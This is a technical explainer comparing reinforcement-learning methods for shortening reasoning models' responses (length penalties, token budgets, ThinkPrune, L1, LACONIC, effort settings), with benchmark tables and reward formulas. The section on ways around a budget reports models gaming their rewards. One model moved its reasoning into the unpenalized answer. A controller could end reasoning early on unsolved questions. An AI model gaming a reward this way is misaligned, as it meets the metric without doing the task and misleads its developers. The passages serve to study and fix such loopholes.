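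The researchers therefore stopped training early, usually after 16 to 20 steps. The table shows the resulting average accuracy and token count on five benchmarks covering maths, coding, science and instruction following. ThinkPrune, the comparison method, shortens responses by lowering the token limit in stages.

| Model | Before training | HMPO | ThinkPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.8%, 23,065 | 82.8%, 12,447 | 75.6%, 8,381 |
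| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.2%, 16,863 | 85.5%, 9,698 | 76.2%, 4,676 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 88.2%, 13,880 | 88.1%, 11,187 | – |

HMPO nearly halved the length of the smallest model's responses without a measurable loss of accuracy, and the reduction carried over from maths to other tasks. ThinkPrune reduced accuracy most on competition maths, where the 35-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 89.6% to 67.7%.

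ThinkPrune's responses were also much shorter, so these results do not show that its kind of penalty is worse. HMPO might have lost as much accuracy at the same length. Zheng and colleagues noticed that ThinkPrune tended to shorten responses too much before its checks, made every 20 steps, detected any drop in accuracy. They also looked at AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, two of the table's five benchmarks, when deciding how early to stop, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

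### Long wrong answers

A length penalty on right answers alone doesn't apply to most of a model's text if its wrong answers are much longer. In *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Song and Zheng (2025) measured answer lengths on AIME 2024 before any training of their own. Right answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 21,859 characters and wrong ones 52,629. Together with the overall mean of 43,176, these figures imply that right answers made up about 16% of the text. For the 7B version, the share was about 31%. Right answers were also usually shorter than wrong answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't explain the whole gap.

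Wrong answers can keep growing while the right ones stay short. Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths with help from a larger teacher model. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored

$$\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{12{,}000-|y|}{4{,}000},\,0,\,1\right)$$

which is 1 up to 8,000 tokens and then falls to 0 at the 12,000-token limit. In the one run for which they plotted lengths, right answers grew but stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average. Wrong answers grew much faster, and their average later fluctuated mostly between 9,000 and 12,000 tokens. Chen and Pang note that nothing in the reward opposed this growth.

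The penalty on right answers probably contributed little to the gap, because it starts at 8,000 tokens and the average right answer was far shorter. The run used a single random seed, and the remaining failures may increasingly have come from hard problems. The run averaged the loss over all tokens in the batch, so the growth doesn't come from dividing each response's loss by its length. A second run that also penalized long wrong answers would show how much difference the missing penalty made.

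Penalizing wrong answers in proportion to their length brings back the incentive to fail quickly. *DAPO*'s penalty is a reasonable compromise. It applies to both right and wrong answers, which discourages wrong answers that run on endlessly, but it starts so close to the length limit that a wrong answer of 500 tokens has no advantage over one of 10,000.

### Accuracy first, then brevity

Song and Zheng's own method, ConciseR, delays the pressure on length until the model can solve the problem reliably. The first stage trains for accuracy on about 59,000 maths problems, with no reward for brevity. The second stage uses about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset and adds a length reward to the score for correctness:

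$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{|y|}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

The program adds the bonus for short responses only when every response to the prompt is correct. A short wrong answer therefore never earns the bonus, and the bonus does not directly push the model to write less on prompts it sometimes gets wrong.

Responses shortened quickly in the second stage. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks rose slightly, from 55.3% to 56.1%. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 and from 73.9% to 76.7% on AMC 2023, which had the largest change.

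This is good evidence that a model can become more concise after accuracy training without losing what it learned. But the scores only compare the model before and after the second stage, so they can't show that the same length reward would have done harm if used from the start. The bonus applies exactly where normalization cancels $\lambda$, so Song and Zheng could not have made the second stage gentler by choosing a smaller $\lambda$. The rule can shorten long wrong answers only through habits that carry over from the prompts the model always solves.

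### Penalizing some tokens more than others

All the penalties so far penalize a useful calculation as much as a repeated one. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, tried to treat the two differently. They started from DECS, which tries to separate the reasoning needed for a correct answer from the text that follows, and penalizes the text that follows. A small text classifier then labels each passage as setting up the reasoning, carrying out a calculation or revising the approach. The new method lowers the penalty by 10% for passages that only set up reasoning and raises it by 10% for passages that repeat an earlier sentence word for word.

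The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with both methods and sampled 16 responses to each of 1,379 maths and science questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 attempts | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECS | 62.07% | 86.08% | 7,188 |
| Higher penalty for repetition only | – | 86.15% | 7,178 |
| Both changes | 62.07% | 87.67% | 6,963 |

The saving was small, at 3.1%, but accuracy did not fall, and the share of questions the model solved at least once was 1.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.8).

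Raising the penalty for repetition changed almost nothing, so most of the saving must have come from lowering the penalty on reasoning, even though one would expect that to make responses longer. Normalization may explain this too. Chen and colleagues point out that changing one token's reward can alter the advantages of other responses in the group, so a lower penalty on useful passages may have strengthened the effect of the penalty on the remaining text.

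## Length budgets and effort settings

A length penalty lowers the reward for every additional token, while under a length budget, length doesn't affect the reward until the response reaches a limit. Suppose two correct answers have 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The shorter one gets 0.05 more reward under a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, but both get the same reward under a budget of 4,000 tokens. A model trained with a budget can therefore keep a useful check that fits within the limit, but the budget doesn't reward it for removing useless ones.

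A response that aims to end just below the limit still risks exceeding it, because a model can't plan the length of its response exactly. If a way of solving a problem takes 3,900 tokens on average, it will often run past a 4,000-token limit, so training favours leaving some margin.

### A limit imposed from outside

The software that runs a model can enforce a length limit without further training. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) did this with their model s1 and called it budget forcing. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. To make the model reason for longer, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. Forcing s1 to continue raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems.

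Forcing a model to stop at a token limit enforces the limit exactly, but it can interrupt the model in the middle of a calculation. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason by imitation. The model solved 95% of MATH500 problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 73% with 4,000 and 34% with 1,000.

ThinkPrune (Hou et al., 2025) applies the limit during training instead. A response that exceeds the limit gets no reward, so the model must learn to finish within it. The limit falls in stages, for example from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Starting at 2,000 would cut off almost every response of a model that usually writes 10,000 tokens, leaving GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

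*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ThinkPrune with ordinary GRPO run with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 9,940 tokens on four maths benchmarks. GRPO reduced this to 4,892 with no length term in the reward, and ThinkPrune reduced it to 3,015. Most of the shortening therefore came from a limit that many training programs impose anyway.

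A model trained with a length limit can exceed that limit when it is later allowed more tokens. The ThinkPrune model's training ended with a limit of 2,000 tokens, but the model averaged 5,440 tokens on AIME 2024 in the same evaluation, which allowed 32,000.

### A target in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow a length given in its prompt, such as "Think for 2,000 tokens". If $n$ is the requested length, the reward for the exact version is

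$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,\big|\,n-|y|\,\big|$$

With $\alpha=0.0003$, an answer 1,000 tokens over or under the target loses 0.3 in reward, so the model has to fill the requested length even after it has solved the problem.

Another version treats $n$ as a maximum:

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n-|y|)+0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

With the same $\alpha$, a correct answer of exactly $n$ tokens gets a reward of 0.5, and one 1,000 tokens shorter gets 0.8. The reward reaches its full value about 1,670 tokens below the limit of $n$, so this version penalizes length near the limit and works as a budget only well below it.

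Aggarwal and Welleck report that the exact version missed its target length by about 3% on average on maths problems, and by 20% to 40% on other questions. Accuracy held up less well in the tests by Liu and colleagues, which started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model. With exact targets, its responses to AIME 2024 competition problems shrank from 8,140 tokens to 4,138, and accuracy fell from 38.8% to 22.0%. On the easier MATH problems, responses grew from 3,019 tokens to 3,734, yet accuracy fell from 85.9% to 82.6%. Because every problem had the same target length, the model lost tokens it needed on the hard problems and used more than it needed on the easier ones.

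### Ways around a budget

A model can satisfy a badly designed budget without becoming more concise. Bondarenko and colleagues wanted a model that could reason on a phone, where memory limits the length of a response. Their first reward penalized only the tokens inside the reasoning block. The model soon learned to close the block early and continue reasoning in its final answer, where tokens were not penalized. They removed the exploit by counting every token in the response. They don't report how often the behaviour occurred.

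Their final method puts a budget $B$ of 1,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens in the prompt and multiplies the reward for correctness by

$$R_{\text{budget}}=\begin{cases}1 & |y|\le(1-m)B\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{|y|-(1-m)B}{2mB} & (1-m)B<|y|\le(1+m)B\\[2pt] 0 & |y|>(1+m)B\end{cases}$$

where $m$ sets the width of the slope. If $B$ is 4,000 and $m$ is 0.25, a right answer earns the full reward up to 3,000 tokens, half of it at 4,000 and nothing beyond 5,000. An answer that exactly uses its budget gets half the reward for any $m$, which gives the model a reason to aim well below the number in the prompt.

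After the training, forced stopping reduced accuracy much less. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 when the software forced an answer at each limit. In the last column, the model could write up to 32,000 tokens, with no forced answer. The coefficient $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, which the researchers used to control how strongly the model adapted to its budgets.

| Training | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | Up to 32,000 |
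|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 34% | 57% | 73% | 83% | 95% |
| Budget reward, $\beta=10^{-3}$ | 62% | 78% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Budget reward, $\beta=10^{-4}$ | 72% | 80% | 84% | 85% | 90% |

With a 6,000-token limit and the larger $\beta$, responses became about 2.4 times shorter on average. The weaker KL penalty gave the best results at 1,000 tokens and the worst with unlimited reasoning, so a developer has to know roughly which budgets users will choose.

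A model can also stay within a budget by stopping before it has solved the question. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, encountered this problem while training a controller, a separate model that guides a reasoning model whose parameters stay fixed. After each paragraph of reasoning, the controller receives the remaining budget, chooses a strategy such as exploring or checking, and writes the opening words of the next paragraph. If the reward only penalizes exceeding the budget, the controller can avoid the penalty by ending the reasoning early on unsolved questions.

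Their reward therefore also penalizes wrong answers that leave part of the budget unused. If $b$ is the unused fraction, which is negative when the reasoning runs over, then

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\alpha\min(b,0) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -\alpha|b| & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The rewards below are for a budget of 4,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.5$. They leave out the 10% margin around the budget within which the researchers applied no penalty.

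| Reasoning tokens | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | −0.375 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.875 | −0.125 |

This reward now makes giving up after 1,000 tokens worse than using the whole budget and failing. The drawback is that on problems the reasoner can't solve at all, the controller does best by using the whole budget.

The trained controller raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 51.3% to 60.0% with 37% fewer tokens. On MATH-500, it used 57% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 92.6% to 85.2%. Training the controller to imitate annotated examples produced most of the saving, cutting tokens by 33% on AIME and 55% on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning then added about three points of accuracy on each benchmark.

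### A limit on the average

A limit on each response treats easy and hard problems alike. Liu and colleagues instead limit the average length, so that a hard problem can take 3,500 tokens if easier ones take fewer. The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[|y|\big]\le B$$

LACONIC approaches this by adjusting the strength of a length penalty as training goes on. Each response is scored as

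$$r-\lambda\,\max\!\left(\frac{|y|-B}{B},\,0\right)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only tokens beyond $B$ cost anything. After each batch, with mean length $\bar L$, the program updates the weight $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\min\!\left(\Lambda,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,\frac{\bar L-B}{B}\right)\right)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes, and $\Lambda$ is its maximum.

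Suppose $B$ is 1,500, $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\lambda$ is currently 0.10. A batch with a mean of 3,000 tokens is at twice the budget, so

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=0.10+0.01\times\frac{3{,}000-1{,}500}{1{,}500}=0.11$$

A right answer of 3,000 tokens now scores 0.89, and one of 1,200 tokens still scores 1. If the next batch averages 1,200 tokens, then

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=0.11+0.01\times\frac{1{,}200-1{,}500}{1{,}500}=0.108$$

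and the longer answer's score rises slightly, to 0.892. If batches stay below the budget, $\lambda$ eventually reaches zero and training becomes ordinary GRPO again.

The maximum $\Lambda$ keeps the penalty from outweighing correctness. A wrong answer within the budget scores 0, so a right answer of the greatest permitted length $L_{\max}$ has to score above 0. This requires

$$\lambda<\frac{B}{L_{\max}-B}$$

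which is 0.6 for a budget of 1,500 tokens and a training limit of 4,000.

Penalizing only the length above the budget $B$ was important. Liu and colleagues also tried the penalty $(|y|-B)/B$ without the cut-off at zero, the usual form in constrained optimization. Under GRPO, this form is equivalent to a penalty on every token, because subtracting the same constant from every response's reward doesn't change the advantages. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with it, mean length fell below ten tokens and accuracy dropped from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered and ended with almost the same accuracy and length as LACONIC.

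They then trained DeepScaleR-1.5B for 300 steps with four budgets. The table gives averages over four maths benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 | – |
| GRPO, no length term | 48.4% | 3,484 | – |
| Budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 23% |
| Budget of 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 | 38% |
| Budget of 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 | 41% |
| Budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 | 64% |

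Mean length stayed near the budget during training, but the benchmark averages exceeded it every time. The constraint applies only to the mix of problems in the training data, and the 4,000-token training limit kept very long responses from raising the training average. The evaluation limit was 32,000 tokens, and AIME problems counted for a quarter of the average. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model wrote 1,556 tokens on MATH and 3,976 on AIME.

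To test whether changing the weight during training helped, the researchers repeated the run at a budget of 1,000 with $\lambda$ held constant. A weight of 0.001 gave 46.8% accuracy with 3,396 tokens, and a weight of 0.05 gave 41.5% with 1,528. The adaptive version was 5.5 points more accurate than the run at 0.05 and used only slightly more tokens. It can push strongly for shorter responses while they are long and then reduce that pressure, which gives the model a chance to recover accuracy.

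However, when every answer in a group is right, GRPO's normalization cancels the scale of any $\lambda$ above zero, as it does with other length penalties, so a lower weight doesn't make those updates gentler. The fixed-weight results show that the size of $\lambda$ still matters overall, presumably because of groups that mix right and wrong answers.

### One budget for several problems

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put three maths problems in one prompt and gave the model 5,120 tokens to solve them all. The reward weights the share of problems solved at 2 and stating all three answers in the required form at 1. It has no term for length.

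Suppose the model's usual solutions would take 1,200, 1,800 and 2,600 tokens, or 5,600 in total, so the third gets cut off. Two right answers earn 2 × 2/3 = 1.33, and the model also loses the format reward. Leaving out 480 tokens of repeated checking, anywhere in the response, raises the total to 3. Extra tokens don't reduce the reward while there is room for all three problems, but once space runs short, using a token on one problem means giving up whatever reward it could have earned on another. The model can therefore learn to use fewer tokens on easy problems without a separate estimate of difficulty.

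The models still used fewer tokens when they solved one problem at a time, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already gone through reinforcement learning for maths, and the larger model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The table shows accuracy and mean token count.

| Test | 1.5B, before | 1.5B, after | 4B, before | 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 40.0%, 8,482 | 33.3%, 3,173 | 70.0%, 20,773 | 83.3%, 17,498 |
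| AMC 2023 | 85.0%, 5,713 | 87.5%, 2,637 | 97.5%, 10,457 | 100.0%, 7,128 |
| Minerva | 43.4%, 5,413 | 48.5%, 2,494 | 66.2%, 4,576 | 68.4%, 3,338 |
| MATH-500 | 91.4%, 3,099 | 87.6%, 1,868 | 97.0%, 5,136 | 97.4%, 3,713 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.1%, 7,017 | 62.9%, 2,969 | 83.3%, 13,069 | 85.2%, 10,717 |

Yang and colleagues describe this as a "free lunch", but the smaller model lost accuracy on two of the five tests. Its loss on AIME 2025 was only two problems, and the larger model's gain there was four, so neither is strong evidence. Its drop on MATH-500 was 19 problems out of 500, which is harder to dismiss. The main experiments also lack a run that gives each problem its own limit of about 1,700 tokens. Such a run would separate the effect of sharing a budget from the effect of a tight limit.

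When Yang and colleagues added a penalty proportional to length, accuracy collapsed, even after they raised the weight on correctness from 2 to 5. The experiment shows that a penalty on every token can be unstable, but it does not support their conclusion that budgets are fundamentally better than penalties. Penalties that apply only to right answers have shortened responses without such a collapse. The collapse must have come from how training proceeded, because the reward did not favour giving up. With a weight of 5, solving one problem in three earns 1.67 on average, and the length penalty can never exceed 1.

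### A setting for effort

Few users know how many tokens a problem needs. DeepSeek (2026), in the technical report on its open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, describes a setting that lets users request more or less thorough reasoning without specifying a length. A line at the start of the prompt gives an effort value $b$ between 1 and 100. The public service, launched in September 2026, offers three levels, low, high and max, which correspond to $b$ values of 50, 75 and 100.

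During reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt several times at each of a few effort levels. The reward includes the term

$$-\min\!\left(C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right),\qquad k(b)=k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ a reference length and $b_{\min}$ the lowest effort used in training. The price of a token is highest at that level and falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) each time the effort rises by $\tau$. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt at the same effort. Otherwise, low-effort responses would tend to get negative advantages simply because their tokens cost more.

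The user can adjust this penalty, which works in the opposite way to a budget. Each token increases the deduction until it reaches $C_{\max}$, after which further tokens add no penalty.

DeepSeek chose the exponential so that length would rise roughly in proportion to effort. Let $p(\ell)$ be the chance of solving a given problem with $\ell$ reasoning tokens. The best length maximizes

$$p(\ell)-k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}$$

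and at that length, one more token adds exactly as much to the chance of success as it costs:

$$p'(\ell)=\frac{k(b)}{L_{\text{norm}}}$$

Now assume that the benefit of each further token shrinks exponentially, $p'(\ell)=a\,e^{-\ell/s}$, where $a$ is the benefit of the first token and $s$ measures how slowly the benefit fades. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

$$\ell^*(b)=s\log\frac{a\,L_{\text{norm}}}{k_0}+\frac{s}{\tau}\,(b-b_{\min})$$

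The two exponentials cancel, leaving a straight line in $b$. For an invented problem with $s=3{,}000$, $a=0.0002$, $L_{\text{norm}}=10{,}000$, $k_0=0.4$, $b_{\min}=25$ and $\tau=25$, the formula gives these lengths:

| Effort | Cost of 10,000 tokens | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 4,800 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 7,800 |
| 75 | 0.05 | 10,800 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 13,800 |

DeepSeek presents this as a local approximation that holds only when the best length is above zero and the deduction has not reached its cap. The report also gives reasons why real lengths may depart from the line: the effort instruction can change how the model reasons, sampling is random, tasks with tools take varying numbers of turns, and normalizing rewards within each subgroup changes the strength of the updates.

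Raising effort from 25 to 100 made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on each of eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Measured lengths grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026, and from 29,100 to 86,100 on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard maths problems. The much larger increase in tokens on Apex fits the formula, in which the slope is proportional to $s$, if reasoning keeps helping for longer on harder problems.

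Response length rose most steeply at the highest effort settings. According to DeepSeek, efforts of 60 to 80 used less than half of the maximum length. If responses at effort 100 are 2.5 times as long as at 25, a linear increase would put that range at 68% to 84% of the maximum. On tasks with tools, the last step up to 100 made the model's output 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, with little gain in accuracy.

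Average accuracy on the eight benchmarks rose from 67.1% at effort 25 to 76.3% at effort 100. More than half of this gain came from Apex, where accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by only 1.3 points.

The effect on accuracy was less regular in coding tasks. DeepSeek ran two coding benchmarks with three scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its turns. Output length rose with effort in all six combinations, but accuracy dipped or levelled off at some intermediate settings in most of them. The report's main text shows one scaffold per benchmark and describes a steady improvement.

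DeepSeek's penalty counts only reasoning tokens, the same choice that led to the exploit in Bondarenko and colleagues' work. However, the measured lengths include all output tokens and still fall at low effort, so moving reasoning into the answer can't account for all of the saving.

### What each design guarantees

Only forced stopping guarantees the length of an individual response. With the other designs, the model learns during training to control its length, and how closely it keeps to a given length depends on the problems it is given later.

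| Design | What the limit or target covers | Result in use |
|---|---|---|
| Forced stopping | reasoning in each response | exact |
| ThinkPrune | each response in training | 3,015 tokens on average after a final limit of 2,000 |
| L1, exact | each response | about 3% off on maths, 20–40% on other questions |
| LACONIC | average over training prompts | 23–64% over budget on benchmarks |
| Batched Contextual Reinforcement | three problems together, in training | 16–63% shorter, with no set length |
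| Effort setting | no set length | 2.0–3.1 times as long at 100 as at 25 |

None of the designs usefully guarantees accuracy. For LACONIC with right-or-wrong rewards, Liu and colleagues prove that accuracy ends at most $B/L_{\max}$ below that of the best policy that meets the budget. With a budget $B$ of 2,000 tokens and a limit $L_{\max}$ of 4,000, that allows a loss of 50 percentage points. The proof also assumes that every update finds the best possible policy, and the bound doesn't cover the accuracy lost by meeting the budget.

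Their measurements are more informative for practical purposes. The table gives each method's accuracy and length on two small models, averaged over the same four maths benchmarks. The methods include Arora and Zanette's penalty on long correct answers.

| Method | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1%, 5,176 | 46.7%, 9,940 |
| GRPO, 4,000-token limit | 48.4%, 3,484 | 44.5%, 4,892 |
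| Arora and Zanette | 47.2%, 3,277 | 43.6%, 4,382 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7%, 2,819 | 43.9%, 3,015 |
| L1, exact | 44.6%, 3,904 | – |
| L1, maximum | 45.4%, 2,231 | – |
| LACONIC | 50.3%, 2,462 | 44.6%, 2,914 |

LACONIC did best overall, but its lead over ThinkPrune is less than a point of accuracy on both models, and the comparison comes from LACONIC's own developers. Both methods gave shorter responses than the penalty, with slightly higher accuracy. L1 was the least accurate, but it is the only one of these methods that lets a single model take a different length target with each prompt. Changing the budget in ThinkPrune or LACONIC requires retraining the model.
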